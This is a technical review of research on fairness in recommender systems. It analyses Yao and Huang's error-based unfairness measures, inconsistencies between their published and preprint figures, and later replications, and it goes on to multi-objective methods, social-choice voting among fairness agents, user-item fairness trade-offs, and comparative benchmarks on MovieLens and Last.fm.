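The most striking result in the table is the fall in error from 0.317 to 0.130, since developers usually expect a fairness penalty to reduce accuracy. But the model without a penalty was very inaccurate to begin with. The true averages are all +0.6 or −0.6, so predicting 0 for every student and course would give a squared error of 0.36, only slightly worse than that model's 0.317.

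A chart in the same paper suggests that ordinary matrix factorisation could do much better. It shows the same model with no fairness penalty and the same two imbalances, and the error scale ends at about 0.14, close to what the value objective achieved. The penalty may have corrected a badly fitted model, and longer training or stronger regularisation might have done the same. Yao and Huang claim only that reducing unfairness does not significantly increase the error.

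On the simulated data, that claim is weaker than it sounds. They used paired t-tests, which compare two models across the same datasets. With three datasets, the average difference has to be about 4.3 times its standard error to count as significant, so a test can easily miss a real difference. The same applies to the scores they call statistically indistinguishable from the best.

Training took 13.46 seconds without a penalty and 43.71 seconds with the value objective. Yao and Huang attribute part of the increase to their implementation, since the penalty should in principle only about double the time.

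### The film ratings

Yao and Huang's second experiment used a MovieLens dataset in which 6,040 users rated 3,883 films. They kept only films from five genres with a noticeable gender difference, and only users who had rated at least 50 of those films, which left 2,953 users and 1,006 films. Women rated romances and musicals higher and more often than men did. Men and women gave action, crime and science-fiction films similar ratings, but men rated far more of them. For example, men rated an average of about 83 action films each, and women about 52.

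Yao and Huang split the ratings at random into a training set and a test set, and repeated this five times. The scores are averages over the five test sets.

| Objective | Error | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.153 | 0.036 |
| Value | 0.886 | 0.223 | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.148 | 0.041 |
| Absolute | 0.887 | 0.235 | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.023 |
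| Underestimation | 0.888 | 0.233 | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.156 | 0.058 |
| Overestimation | 0.885 | 0.234 | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Non-parity | 0.887 | 0.236 | 0.126 | 0.110 | 0.152 | 0.010 |

The effects were much smaller on the film data. The value objective lowered value unfairness by 5%, from 0.234 to 0.223, with a margin of error of 0.006 or 0.007 on each figure. It matched the specialised objectives on underestimation (0.102) and overestimation (0.148). The other objectives changed value unfairness by at most 0.002. Error hardly changed in any row. Because the baseline was sound this time, the film results are better evidence than the course results that these penalties barely reduce accuracy, though the penalties also did little to improve fairness.

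Non-parity was the exception, falling from 0.036 to 0.010 when training optimised it directly. It is easy to reduce because training can shift the bias terms of all women or all men by a few hundredths of a star, which hardly affects anything else.

Non-parity also fell to 0.015 under the overestimation objective and rose to 0.058 under the underestimation objective. The genre statistics suggest that a developer need not worry about the increase. Weighting each genre's average by how often women and men rated it gives about 3.56 stars for women and 3.50 for men, a gap of roughly 0.06 in the actual ratings. This is approximate because it counts a film once for each of its genres. If the predicted gap runs in the same direction, the underestimation objective brought it closer to the actual gap, and the parity objective removed most of a difference that exists in the ratings.

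A reviewer of Yao and Huang's conference submission said that they had not discussed the slight effects on the other measures. In the published version, they discuss these effects for the courses but say little about them for the films.

Smoothing the penalty probably limited the gains. It squares small differences, so a film with a gap of 0.234 stars adds only 0.055 to its part of the penalty, while the average squared error is 0.887. On the simulated courses, a gap of 0.649 adds 0.42, compared with an error of 0.317. These are test scores, so they only indicate the balance during training, but with equal weights, reducing unfairness would have lowered the film model's training loss only slightly.

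Yao and Huang did not try a larger weight, which might have improved fairness further but reduced accuracy. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) varied the weights on two other fairness penalties from 0 to 5, using a neural recommender and a smaller MovieLens collection. Ranking accuracy was highest with almost no penalty (an NDCG of 0.344) and 5–10% lower at the high settings. The finding that fairness barely reduces accuracy may therefore hold only for light penalties.

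Yao and Huang found that when ratings are especially sparse, a model that is fairer on its training ratings is not always fairer on new ones. Most commercial catalogues are sparser than their film data, which excluded users with fewer than 50 ratings. Yao and Huang also tested only one simple kind of model and two groups of users.

### Figures that don't agree

Overestimation and underestimation unfairness should add up to value unfairness, which provides a check on both tables. On the simulated courses, they do so exactly in two rows and to within 0.006 in three others, while the row for the value objective is off by 0.017. On the films, the sum is too high by 0.025 to 0.027 in every row, as already noted for the model without a penalty.

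Yao and Huang do not explain the excess. Its steadiness suggests that the program treated some films differently for different measures, perhaps films that only women or only men had rated in the test set. The excess has little effect on comparisons between film objectives, since it appears in every row. The number of runs is also uncertain. The workshop paper reports the same scores as the conference paper but describes three random splits of the film data and 500 training steps, rather than five splits and 250 steps.

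An earlier preprint raises a bigger problem, because its results are quite different. There, Yao and Huang used 1,704 users and 1,343 films, and the value objective cut value unfairness on the films by 90%, from 0.063 to 0.006. On the simulated courses, the preprint showed conflicts among the error-based measures that are missing from the published table:

- The underestimation objective raised overestimation unfairness from 0.024 to 0.027.
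- The overestimation objective raised underestimation unfairness from 0.019 to 0.027.
- The absolute objective raised value unfairness from 0.037 to 0.051.

The preprint's scores cannot come from the printed formulas, under which absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness. With the value objective, the preprint reports an absolute unfairness of 0.049 on the courses and a value unfairness of 0.000. The published figures fit the formulas far better and are more trustworthy. The chart mentioned above seems to have been carried over from the preprint, since its scale for value unfairness ends at about 0.04, while the published table gives 0.649 for the same situation.

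Both versions conclude that no single objective was best and that practitioners must choose. In the preprint, this conclusion rested partly on the conflict between overestimation and underestimation, which was also the reason for trying a combined objective. In the published version, optimising either of these measures reduced the other on the simulated courses, so the conclusion there rests mainly on parity. On the films, optimising either one increased the other, by 0.003 and 0.005, but the 0.003 increase is within the margin of error.

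### Later experiments

Vassøy and Langseth wrote in 2023 that Yao and Huang's error-based measures were among the few to have gained some recognition in later research on fairness to users. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) still bases its equity metric on one of them, value unfairness. Fewer experiments appear to train on one of the five measures and report the others, and the two most informative are several years old.

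In 2018, Farnadi and colleagues ran Yao and Huang's models again on a similar selection of MovieLens data, with 1,305 films. They divided the ratings into five parts and tested on each part in turn. They report three of the six models:

| Objective | RMSE | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.944 | 0.395 | 0.282 | 0.139 | 0.256 | 0.084 |
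| Value | 0.948 | 0.390 | 0.279 | 0.140 | 0.250 | 0.131 |
| Non-parity | 0.945 | 0.396 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.252 | 0.083 |

The value objective reduced value unfairness by only about 1%. It raised non-parity from 0.084 to 0.131, which is more than twice the real gap estimated above for nearly the same ratings, so the increase is harder to explain as a move towards accuracy. The parity objective barely improved even non-parity, the measure it targets, although it had cut non-parity by 72% in Yao and Huang's experiment. Shorter training may be part of the reason, since Farnadi and colleagues trained for only 100 passes.

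Noise from the small number of raters probably sets a minimum for the film scores. Farnadi and colleagues had an average of about 68 test ratings per film. If women gave a quarter of them, a model whose errors had no systematic gender gap would still have a value unfairness of about 0.21 on such a film. Much of the 0.395 may therefore be unfairness that no objective can remove, so a small percentage change in the score can mean a larger percentage change in the part that training can influence.

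The penalty had modest effects on other data too. *FairRoad* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 175,105 Yelp reviews. Adding a measure to the loss lowered that measure by 2% for value unfairness, 7% for absolute unfairness, 4% for overestimation and 12% for non-parity. On simulated course ratings, the reductions were 10%, 3%, 12% and 2%, respectively.

Fang and colleagues also optimise a single measure, but they do it by adding invented users to the data and leaving the loss unchanged. For each invented user, their method calculates how every possible rating would shift the items' vectors and so change the predictions for real users. It adjusts the ratings in the direction that lowers the chosen measure, keeps the 200 largest and rounds them to permitted values. Adding one invented user for every 50 real ones reduced value unfairness by 29% on the simulated courses and 19% on Yelp.

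They also scored each version on the measures it had not targeted. The table shows the results for the simulated courses. Fang and colleagues left out underestimation unfairness, so the last column gives it as value unfairness minus overestimation unfairness, which follows from the identity.

| Measure targeted | Value | Absolute | Overestimation | Non-parity | Underestimation (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
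| None | 0.280 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.041 | 0.136 |
| Value | 0.199 | 0.099 | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| Absolute | 0.275 | 0.086 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| Overestimation | 0.246 | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.057 | 0.147 |
| Non-parity | 0.285 | 0.107 | 0.134 | 0.032 | 0.151 |

Here each of the four objectives gave the best result on the measure it targeted, so the value objective no longer matched the others on theirs. It left overestimation unfairness at 0.123, while targeting that measure directly reduced it to 0.099. This is better evidence than Yao and Huang's published course results that the choice among error-based measures matters. Targeting overestimation also seems to have made underestimation unfairness slightly worse, from 0.136 to 0.147. If so, a developer who wanted to spare users unsuitable recommendations would have increased the group difference in missed suitable ones. The value objective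 was still the best general choice because it lowered every error-based measure, including the implied one, both here and on Yelp.

The conflict with parity is more surprising in this dataset, because every simulated student likes every course with the same probability of 0.4. The groups differ only in which courses they rate, so a system could both satisfy parity and predict accurately. Yet targeting any of the three error-based measures raised non-parity, and targeting non-parity raised value unfairness from 0.280 to 0.285. The smallest of these changes may be due to chance, as Fang and colleagues give no margins of error. On Yelp, non-parity stayed at 0.033 under all the error-based targets.

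It is also doubtful whether the simulated results would carry over to new ratings. Likes in this dataset are random, so no model can predict unseen ratings with an RMSE below about 0.98. Fang and colleagues report 0.630, which is possible only on ratings the model was trained on. If they calculated the unfairness scores on the same ratings, the table shows how well each target works on training data, and Yao and Huang's warning about sparse ratings also applies.

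## Experiments that combine several fairness goals

A developer who cares about several forms of unfairness can include a measure of each in the same objective. Yao and Huang tried a simple version, minimising the sum of overestimation and underestimation unfairness along with the prediction error.

### The sum of over- and underestimation

In their workshop paper, Yao and Huang say that this combined objective came close to the lowest score on every measure except parity. Their conference paper suggests it to practitioners as a possible default. Neither paper's tables include it. The scores appear only in the earlier preprint:

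| Data | Objective | Error | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | None | 0.252 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.221 |
| Courses | Value | 0.238 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.218 |
| Courses | Combined | 0.242 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.212 |
| Films | None | 0.843 | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
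| Films | Value | 0.850 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| Films | Combined | 0.857 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.036 |

The preprint's scores don't fit the printed formulas, so any comparison of the combined objective with the value objective is unreliable. On these scores, the combined objective looks better. On the films, for example, it left absolute unfairness at 0.006 instead of 0.030, but it also raised the error from 0.843 to 0.857, which Yao and Huang report as a statistically significant increase.

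The formulas are a better guide. They make the combined objective identical to the value objective except for the smoothing, which squares any gap smaller than 1. With $O$ for the gap in overestimation on an item and $D$ for the gap in underestimation, as before, the value penalty on that item is

$$(O-D)^2 = O^2 + D^2 + 2\,|O|\,|D|$$

and the combined penalty is only $O^2 + D^2$. The cross term has a plus sign because $O$ and $D$ never have the same sign. If the predictions are too high for both groups, or too low for both, either $O$ or $D$ is zero and the two penalties are identical. They differ only on items where the groups' average errors have opposite signs.

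Suppose the average error on a course is −0.1 for women and +0.7 for men. The value penalty is 0.64 and the combined penalty is 0.50. The value penalty pushes the two errors towards each other with equal force, and would fall to zero if both ended at +0.3. The combined penalty pushes the men's error down seven times as hard as it pushes the women's error up, and falls to zero only when neither group has an average error. When the two errors have opposite signs, the combined penalty therefore works partly as an extra penalty for inaccuracy, which is a reason to use it. However, the value penalty is up to twice as large on these items, which include the worst cases, where a system underrates a course for women and overrates it for men.

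In the published course results, the value objective was within the margin of error of the best score on every error-based measure. This matches the workshop paper's account of the combined objective, as expected, since the two penalties are so similar. Neither penalty improves parity much. Parity can conflict with accurate predictions, so a developer who wants both has to compromise.

### Weights, limits and frontiers

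The most common way to combine goals is a weighted sum. With two fairness measures, training minimises

$$J + w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2$$

where $J$ is the ordinary loss and the developer chooses both weights.

The weights are hard to choose because the measures have different scales. In the published film results, the model without a fairness penalty had a value unfairness of 0.234 and a non-parity of 0.036. Squared, these are about 0.055 and 0.0013, so with equal weights value unfairness would count about 42 times as much. Dividing each measure by its starting value would even out their contributions, but the effects would still differ because non-parity was easy to reduce on the film data and value unfairness was not. A developer usually has to train several models to find out what a given pair of weights does.

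A weighted sum can also miss good compromises altogether. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no goal can be improved without worsening another. Of the six models that Yao and Huang trained on the simulated courses, four are on the frontier if we compare only these six and only on value unfairness and non-parity:

| Objective | Value unfairness | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.245 | 0.324 |
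| Overestimation | 0.296 | 0.321 |
| Absolute | 0.535 | 0.294 |
| Non-parity | 0.697 | 0.251 |

One way to combine the two goals is to choose the model with the lowest sum of value unfairness and $k$ times non-parity. This rule selects the value model when $k$ is below about 6.2 and the parity model when $k$ is above that. No weight selects either of the models in between, because on a graph of the two measures they lie on the worse side of the straight line that joins the value and parity models.

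Training searches over far more possibilities than these six finished models, but the same thing happens there whenever the best attainable outcomes bulge away from the ideal point in this way. It cannot happen if the problem is convex, meaning that a mixture of two solutions is always allowed and is at least as good as the average of the two, but matrix factorisation is not convex.

A developer can instead set a limit on one measure and minimise another, which can select models that no weighted sum would. Among the course models with a value unfairness of at most 0.6, for example, the absolute model has the lowest non-parity, but no weighted sum would have selected it. A limit is also easier to justify than a weight because it is in the measure's own units, such as a tenth of a star. However, there may be no model that meets the limit, and a model that meets it on the training ratings may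 exceed it on new ones.

Developers who don't want to commit to one set of weights or limits in advance can train many models with different settings, score them all on held-out ratings, and discard every model that another one matches or beats on all measures. The remaining models form the frontier, and someone then chooses among them after seeing how much each improvement worsens the other measures. Training time rises quickly with the number of goals. Five settings for each of three measures make 125 models, which would take about an hour and a half to train at the speed of Yao and Huang's value objective on the simulated courses. The search could be impractical with a large commercial model.

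### Fairness rules in a richer model

In 2018, Farnadi and colleagues added fairness goals to a recommender written in probabilistic soft logic, a language in which the developer states weighted rules of thumb. One rule might be that if two users are similar and one of them rates a film highly, the other will too. Ratings and other quantities run from 0 to 1. The program turns "A implies B" into the penalty $\max(0, A-B)$ and looks for the predicted ratings that minimize the weighted sum of the penalties. Each fairness goal is another rule, whose weighted penalties are added to that sum.

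The paper's fairness rules introduce two quantities for each film, one summarising women's ratings and one summarising men's, and push them closer together. Further rules do the same for each genre. The comparison does not use the true ratings of women and men, so these rules aim for parity on each film and genre, even though the paper also scores the models on error-based measures.

| Rules in the model | RMSE | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation | Non-parity |
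|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and film averages only | 0.997 | 0.385 | 0.302 | 0.104 | 0.280 | 0.144 |
| Averages and similar ratings | 0.922 | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| The same, with fairness rules | 0.908 | 0.358 | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Averages, similar ratings, demographics and genres | 0.916 | 0.357 | 0.260 | 0.177 | 0.180 | 0.206 |
| The same, with fairness rules | 0.911 | 0.357 | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.177 | 0.160 |

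As their form suggests, the fairness rules cut non-parity by 29% in the simpler model and 22% in the fuller one, but barely changed value unfairness. Plain matrix factorisation had a value unfairness of 0.395 on the same data, so nearly all of the improvement on that measure came from the richer model. A developer who looked only at the final scores might wrongly credit the fairness rules for that improvement.

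None of the models Farnadi and colleagues tested was best on every fairness metric, which is a narrower result than their conclusion that no model can be fair on all of them. The model that uses only averages had the lowest underestimation unfairness (0.104), but it also had the largest error and the highest absolute and overestimation unfairness in their table, so choosing a system by underestimation unfairness alone would have been a bad decision.

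The fairness rules also made the predictions slightly more accurate. A plausible reason is that many of the films had few ratings from women. Pulling the two groups' predictions together lets the model use men's ratings to stabilize its estimates for women, which can improve accuracy as long as the groups' tastes don't differ too much.

Two years later, Dickens, Singh and Getoor (2020), in *HYPERFAIR*, gave non-parity and value unfairness separate rules so that a developer could weight them independently. Non-parity is easy to express as a rule because it is calculated from predictions alone. Value unfairness also depends on the true ratings, which the system doesn't have when it makes a prediction, so its rule uses each group's average rating in the training data instead. They tested the rules on about 450,000 film ratings, with both fairness weights set to 1.

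| Fairness rules | RMSE | Value | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.931 | 0.330 | 0.0270 |
| Non-parity | 0.945 | 0.338 | 0.0215 |
| Value | 0.932 | 0.333 | 0.0267 |
| Both | 0.932 | 0.331 | 0.0274 |

The non-parity rule alone lowered non-parity by 20%, but this gain disappeared when the model included both rules. Dickens and colleagues suggest that the two measures may oppose each other, which agrees with the algebra. Still, the experiment is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the value rule did not lower value unfairness even on its own, and the non-parity score of the model with the non-parity rule varied a good deal between test sets (standard deviation 0.005).

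The fairness rules each had a weight of 1, which was probably too low to show whether the goals conflict. In another experiment, Dickens and colleagues took the finished predictions of a different model, applied one fairness rule to them, and varied its weight from 0 to 10,000. Non-parity started to fall only at a weight of 10 or 100 (the paper gives both figures), then dropped almost to zero with a moderate increase in error. Value unfairness did not improve at first and declined only over part of the range, perhaps because the training averages were poor estimates of the true ones. The need for large weights is unsurprising, because the ordinary rules add penalties for each of some 90,000 predicted ratings, while non-parity is a single number.

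In the same paper, Dickens and colleagues reran three of Yao and Huang's models with 500 training steps and found that the parity objective reduced non-parity by 71%, from 0.0371 to 0.0106, almost exactly as in the original experiment. Short training therefore seems to be why Farnadi and colleagues found almost no reduction.

### Letting fairness concerns vote

Social choice theory studies how to turn several people's preferences into one decision. Aird, All and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, use it to combine fairness goals without retraining the recommender. Each goal becomes a fairness agent, a small program that scores the fairness of recent recommendations by its own measure and ranks items to promote. The recommender produces a list for the user, and a voting rule then merges it with the agents' rankings. The fairness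 measures needn't be smooth, because they don't have to go into a training loss.

The real-world data come from Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers, and include 110,371 loans or ratings by 4,005 lenders. One agent promotes large loans, which make up about 4% of the items, with a target of 30% of recommendations. The other promotes loans to the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates, with a target of 20%. Each agent's score is its loans' share of the last 100 users' recommendation lists divided by its target, so a score of 1 means it has reached the target.

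When a user arrives, the system first decides which agents may vote. Aird and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. "Least Fair" admits only the agent with the lowest score. "Lottery" draws one agent at random, with chances proportional to

$$(1 - \text{fairness score}) \times \text{compatibility}^2$$

where compatibility, between 0 and 1, estimates how receptive this user is to the agent's items. Suppose one agent has a fairness score of 0.6 and a compatibility of 0.5, and the other has 0.8 and 1. The products are 0.1 and 0.2, so the second agent wins the draw two times in three, even though the first is further from its target. "Weighted" admits both agents and uses these products to weight their votes.

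The system then needs a voting rule. The simplest, rescoring, adds a fixed bonus to the recommender's score for each protected item. Borda gives each item points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. Copeland scores each item by how many one-on-one comparisons with other items it wins. Ranked Pairs also compares items two at a time, but it accepts the results in order from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

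A small example shows how much the voting rule can matter. The recommender ranks four loans in the order A, B, C, D, while an agent wants to promote D and is indifferent among the rest. The recommender's vote has a weight of 0.6 and the agent's 0.4. Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and tied places share their points equally. The weighted totals are 2.2 for A, 1.6 for B, 1.0 for C and 1.2 for D, so D rises to third place. Under Copeland, D loses every comparison by 0.6 to 0.4 and stays last. If the weights were reversed, D would win every comparison and rank first under Copeland, but would only tie with A under Borda.

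In the experiments, Copeland tended to give the fairest but least accurate lists, while rescoring tended to give the most accurate but least fair, with Borda in between. Ranked Pairs performed much like Copeland on the Kiva data, but on simulated data it was less fair and less accurate than rescoring with weighted votes. Aird and colleagues think the treatment of ties is partly responsible, because the agents are indifferent between most items. Copeland counts a tie as half a win, whereas Ranked Pairs breaks ties at random. When users were randomly ordered, weighted allocation worked badly with both pairwise rules because the agents split their influence and the recommender outvoted them.

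Least Fair has a different weakness, which the paper calls starvation. If one agent's score is slow to improve, the system keeps choosing that agent and never chooses the other. In one simulation, the first users to arrive had little interest in the items of the agent with the lowest fairness score, but Least Fair kept choosing that agent. With Ranked Pairs, this eventually produced fairer lists than weighted votes did, but accuracy fell substantially. With most voting rules, fairness stopped improving at some point.

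Voting still requires setting weights. Aird and colleagues set the bonus by hand at 0.6 for large loans and 0.3 for the neglected countries, because the target for large loans was harder to reach. They also had to choose the recommender's own voting weight, which leaves the agents with no influence if it is too high and reduces accuracy if it is too low. Voting also cannot add items that the recommender left out, because the agents only reorder the 50 loans it returns. If large loans appeared among those 50 in proportion to their 4% share, there would be only two, so they could make up at most 20% of a final list of ten.

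Aird and colleagues describe the study as very preliminary. It used only two agents, both with the same kind of fairness measure, and the researchers expect Kiva to need five to ten agents. The simulated data had no true preferences to test against, so "accuracy" there means closeness to the original list. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) later combined agents with different definitions of fairness and report that the approach worked across multiple datasets.

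Recent papers extend the design more than they test it. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) adapts it to matching candidates with jobs. It notes that rules based on pairwise majorities favour the matches that win most comparisons, while Borda tends to leave more room for niche objectives. It recommends choosing the rule to suit the use case. *Fair Agents* (2026) proposes language-model agents that represent different stakeholders, with tourism as an example, and would combine their preferences by a formal voting rule. The voting rule would provide formal guarantees that language models lack, and the models could explain the compromise in words, which a voting rule cannot do. The proposal is conceptual, and experiments are still to come.

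*Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* shows one reason tests are scarce. It describes the voting system as the closest work in spirit to its own, but leaves it out of the experiments because voting would require a utility function for each fairness concern and separate vote calibration for each of four datasets. This leaves open how voting compares with simpler ways of reordering lists.

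*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that experts currently choose the agents, and suggests that each agent could represent a group of stakeholders instead of a definition of fairness. This would let the people affected influence the lists directly, but the dispute would then be about which groups get an agent and how much each vote counts.

### Fairness to users and to items

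Both Kiva agents serve borrowers, and the lenders bear any loss of accuracy. Aird and colleagues suggested but did not test a further agent that would track each lender's loss and try to keep the losses similar. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg studied this conflict between users and items mathematically, in a model where fairness means doing as well as possible for whoever is worst off.

In that model, which Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, set out, the system recommends one item to each user, choosing at random with probabilities it can set. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the probability that user $i$ gets item $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the benefit if that happens, such as the chance of a purchase. The model assumes that the user and the item's provider benefit equally. Each side's outcome is then a fraction of the best it could possibly get:

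$$U_i = \frac{\sum_j \rho_{ij} w_{ij}}{\max_j w_{ij}}, \qquad I_j = \frac{\sum_i \rho_{ij} w_{ij}}{\sum_i w_{ij}}$$

A user scores 1 by always getting their favourite item, and an item scores 1 if every user gets it. Higher is better here, unlike in the measures of unfairness above. The system maximises the lowest $U_i$ subject to a limit on how badly any item may do:

$$\max_\rho\ \min_i U_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_j I_j \ \ge\ \gamma\, I^*_{\min}$$

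$I^*_{\min}$ is the highest score that the system could guarantee to every item if it ignored users' interests, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of that score that it must guarantee. When $\gamma = 0$, every user gets their favourite item and the lowest user score is 1. The price of item fairness is how far this score falls when $\gamma = 1$. Because the system chooses probabilities, it can mix any two policies, so the frontier has no inward bulge like the one described earlier. Greenwood and colleagues expect a penalty to behave much like their constraint.

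The loss to users from item fairness depends on how much their tastes differ. Suppose there are two items, and every user gets a benefit of 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. If half the users prefer each item, recommending everyone their favourite is also the fairest policy for the items, so users lose nothing. If all users prefer the same item, the fairest policy for the items recommends each one half of the time, and every user's score falls from 1 to 0.56. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the less popular item gets a quarter of the recommendations and each user's score is 0.78.

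Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for any number of items and two types of user with exactly opposite preferences. The loss to users from item fairness is smallest when the two types are equally common, and grows as either type comes to dominate. They conclude that a platform should apply item fairness across its whole market rather than separately within groups of similar users, whose tastes vary less.

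When item fairness reduces the benefit to users, new users may lose the most. For example, three items might give one type of user benefits of 1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other type 0.1, 0.2 and 1. With no data on a new user, the system estimates the benefits as the average of the two types, which is 0.55, 0.2 and 0.55. Neither type likes the middle item much, but the fairness constraint requires the system to show it to someone. It gives a known user 20% of the benefit of their favourite item. The estimate for a new user is 36%, so showing it to new users seems to sacrifice less benefit, even though they also get only 20%.

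The objective doesn't prevent this, because it protects the worst-off user only according to the system's estimates. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, without an item constraint, wrong estimates in a setting like this one need not lower the worst-off user's score by more than half. With the strictest constraint, they can eliminate nearly all of it. The paper also cites earlier work by Farastu, Mattei and Burke, who argued that the burden of item fairness falls mostly on users with flexible tastes, which gives people a reason to appear fussier than they are.

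To see whether these effects occur in practice, Greenwood and colleagues built a prototype that recommends computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv. The users were 20,512 authors, and the items were 14,307 papers posted in 2020. The benefit $w_{ij}$ was the similarity between the text of a new paper and the closest of the author's earlier papers. This similarity helped predict whether the author later cited the paper, but it explained only about 9% of the variation, so it is a rough measure of what people want to read. Item fairness is a real issue in this setting, because on average more than 47% of papers in the prototype had less than a 0.0001% probability of being recommended to anyone, even with as many users as papers.

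Each of ten runs sampled 500 authors and 200 papers and solved the problem for 50 values of $\gamma$. The worst-off user lost little from item fairness until $\gamma$ reached about 0.9, after which the loss rose steeply. A platform could therefore give every paper most of the attainable guarantee with little loss to the worst-off user. The loss was larger when all the authors in a sample came from one cluster with similar interests, as the theory predicts.

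Item fairness harmed new users less in the experiment than in the theorem's worst case. Greenwood and colleagues treated a random tenth of the authors as newcomers and assigned them the average preferences of the rest. The worst-off newcomer did badly, but did almost as badly without any item-fairness constraint. This result is an average over random samples and doesn't rule out the worst case on a platform with different users.

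The assumption that both sides benefit equally is reasonable for a purchase, but an employer may not want the applicant who most wants the job. Greenwood and colleagues expect the price of fairness to be higher, and possibly unlimited, when the two sides' interests differ. The model also recommends only one item at a time and leaves out the platform's total performance, which few companies would sacrifice for one user or one paper.

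*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) drops the assumption of shared benefit. It deals with services such as dating sites, where people on each side have preferences and appear in the other side's lists. It treats recommendations as fair if nobody would prefer someone else's opportunities to appear. Recommendations that maximise the total benefit can fail this test. Suppose two men want the only place on a woman's list, she likes them equally, and the benefit of the place is 1 to the keener man and 0.9 to the other. Always giving the keener man the place maximises the total but leaves the other with nothing.

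The paper proposes Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together instead of adding them. Suppose two men want one place, which is worth 1 to the keener man and 0.9 to the other. If the keener man gets it with probability $p$, the product of their expected benefits is $p \times 0.9(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. The product falls to zero if anyone gets nothing, so maximizing it protects the people at the bottom without a separate fairness penalty. Changing the units of one man's benefit also leaves the best $p$ the same, which removes part of the scaling problem that weighted sums have.

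Research on two-sided fairness in recommenders built on large language models is limited. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, counts a study as two-sided only if it evaluates or optimises both sides together, and finds few such studies for some kinds of bias. It attributes the gaps to measurement problems. Datasets rarely record protected attributes of providers, such as gender, and what counts as a benefit to a provider differs between domains.

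## Comparisons of methods and measures under a common protocol

Most of the experiments described so far compare a new method with an untreated recommender, on data and scores that the method's inventors chose, so they cannot show whether one method works better than another. A few research groups have since run many methods, or many measures, on the same data, and their results often disagree. Sometimes the measures have different aims, and a developer has to choose between them. In other cases a formula does not do what its inventors intended, and the developer should correct or drop it.

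### Eight methods on film and music data

Boratto and colleagues found 15 published methods for making recommenders fairer to users and managed to run eight of them, which required e-mailing researchers whose code was missing or incomplete. They tested each method on ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and on listening records from 268 users of the music service Last.fm, dividing the users by gender and into two age groups.

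Boratto and colleagues report two gaps. One, the equity gap, is the difference between the groups' RMSE or NDCG scores. They call it "demographic parity", which can be confusing because that name usually refers to equal predictions across groups, the goal on which the non-parity measure is based.

The independence gap is closer to non-parity. It is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares two whole distributions. The gap is the largest difference, at any number of stars, between the share of women's predictions at or below that number and the same share for men. If 40% of the predictions for women and 46% of those for men are at most 3.5 stars, the gap is at least 0.06. Two groups with the same average prediction can still have a gap if their predictions are spread differently.

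Four of the methods show the range of results. Kamishima and colleagues (2018) add a penalty to the training loss for any dependence between predicted ratings and the user's group. Ashokan and Haas (2021) leave training unchanged and shift the predictions by the average difference between the groups. Li and colleagues (2021) reorder finished lists to narrow the accuracy gap between groups while keeping overall accuracy as high as possible. Burke and colleagues (2018) infer each user's tastes from similar users, drawn in equal numbers from both groups. The table gives each score before and after treatment.

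| Method | Data and groups | Accuracy | Equity gap | Independence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamishima | Films, gender | RMSE 0.863 → 0.870 | 0.029 → 0.046 | 0.056 → 0.032 |
| Kamishima | Films, age | RMSE 0.863 → 0.872 | 0.039 → 0.031 | 0.084 → 0.018 |
| Kamishima | Music, gender | RMSE 1.172 → 1.179 | 0.014 → 0.029 | 0.067 → 0.029 |
| Kamishima | Music, age | RMSE 1.172 → 1.183 | 0.045 → 0.065 | 0.124 → 0.047 |
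| Ashokan and Haas | Films, gender | RMSE 0.867 → 0.868 | 0.030 → 0.029 | 0.056 → 0.034 |
| Ashokan and Haas | Films, age | RMSE 0.867 → 0.871 | 0.041 → 0.048 | 0.074 → 0.026 |
| Li | Films, gender | NDCG 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.020 → 0.015 | 0.026 → 0.006 |
| Li | Music, age | NDCG 0.163 → 0.164 | 0.033 → 0.044 | 0.018 → 0.005 |
| Burke | Films, gender | NDCG 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.032 → 0.115 |

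Kamishima's method always narrowed the independence gap it targets, but it widened the equity gap in three of four cases. Women already had larger errors than men on the film data (first row). If women supplied about a quarter of the ratings, the figures imply that the method raised their RMSE by about 0.02 and the men's by only 0.003. A small overall loss of accuracy can therefore be a much larger loss for the group that a developer wants to protect.

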